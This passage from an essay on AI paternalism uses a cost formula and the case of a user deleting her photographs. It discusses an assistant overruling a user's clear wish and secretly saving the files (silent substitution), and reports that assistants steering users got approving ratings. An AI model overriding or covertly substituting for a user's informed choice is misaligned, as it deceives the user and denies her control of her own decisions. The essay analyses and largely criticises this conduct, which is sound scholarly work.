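Mill's man can't answer a warning before he reaches the bridge. Someone in that position has only two options, which are to let him go or to stop him. Let L be the cost of going along with a mistake and S the cost of overriding a real wish. Stopping him has the lower expected cost when the probability of a mistake is above

S / (S + L)

If the harm of falling is 1,000 and the harm of being held back for a few seconds is 10, it makes sense to grab him even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that he doesn't know about the bridge. Few people would object afterwards, even if they had known. An insulin pump that receives an order for ten times the usual dose should likewise pause and sound an alarm, even though a few users will have meant it.

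The threshold is low only if S is small, as it usually is for a brief pause. The case for intervening is also stronger when the person can't make use of a warning. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. If the folder also held the only photographs of her sister's children, the assistant would have a reason to act that isn't paternalistic, since it would be protecting the sister.

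One warning may not be enough when the loss would be grave and permanent. After Helen's second request, there is still a 17 per cent chance that she is mistaken. If another warning, worded differently, would catch half of the remaining mistaken people and deter 5 per cent of the sincere ones, the expected loss would fall from 17 to about 11. Feinberg's higher standard for irreversible choices also supports a second warning. The assistant could ask her to confirm that she knows there is no backup, which is harder to do by accident than clicking "yes".

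But the formula sets no fixed limit on when a helper may overrule someone. If losing the photographs were rated at 1,000 instead of 100, under the formula the assistant should overrule Helen unless the chance of a mistake was below 4 per cent. Whoever set the loss high enough could justify overruling almost anyone, however clearly that person had explained their choice. Expected losses are useful for deciding how to inform someone and how long to pause. But once Helen has shown that she understands, the assistant should limit itself to protections she knows about and can refuse, such as a 30-day recovery period.

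### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules mostly favour informing the user and then letting them decide. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

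The constitution also says that Claude may suggest another route to the user's goal, but shouldn't do something other than what the user requested unless they explicitly ask. If Claude declines, it should say so rather than hand over a weaker result while pretending otherwise. Secretly saving Helen's photographs would break these rules. Its usefulness wouldn't excuse it, because Anthropic generally ranks being ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful when the two conflict.

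When OpenAI announced a 2025 version of its Model Spec, since revised, it said that models should work to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback. Under that version, models should also briefly point out when a request might conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's final decision once the user understands the concern. This is close to soft paternalism, which also makes the person's understanding a condition for respecting their decision.

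OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version of the Model Spec lists faithfulness to human intent and human agency among its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend. For example, if Helen had mentioned her divorce last week, the assistant should consider it much more likely that she wants the photographs gone.

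These values can conflict when an assistant acts on its own. OpenAI says, in an explanation of its approach to the Model Spec, that models doing such work should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. That supports keeping deleted files recoverable, but it doesn't settle how much evidence of a mistake an assistant needs before it interrupts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Helen's request would be a better example because the considerations don't all favor the same response.

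### How users judge an assistant that steers them

Users' approval is a poor guide to whether an assistant has respected their choices. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

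Some of these users may simply have liked being agreed with or told what to do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, which isn't necessarily harmful. Others later regretted sending messages the assistant had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given at the end of a conversation can't capture later regret. An assistant trained on such ratings might therefore learn to make people's decisions for them as well as to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

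Users can also welcome help that goes beyond what they asked for. *Behavior Latticing* recorded 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred their motives and proposed things an AI agent could do for them. Across 140 ratings, participants judged these proposals significantly better at meeting their underlying needs than proposals made without the inferred motives, and about as useful in the short term. Because participants only rated proposals, the study supports offering people something other than the literal task, but it doesn't show how they would feel if the agent did it without asking.

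In the online robot experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, some versions of the robot acted without asking. Only a teddy bear and a ball were at stake, so the results provide little evidence about requests that people care about.

Ratings are least informative about silent substitution. If the assistant secretly saves Helen's photographs online, she will rate it as if it had deleted them and have no reason to complain until the photographs turn up.
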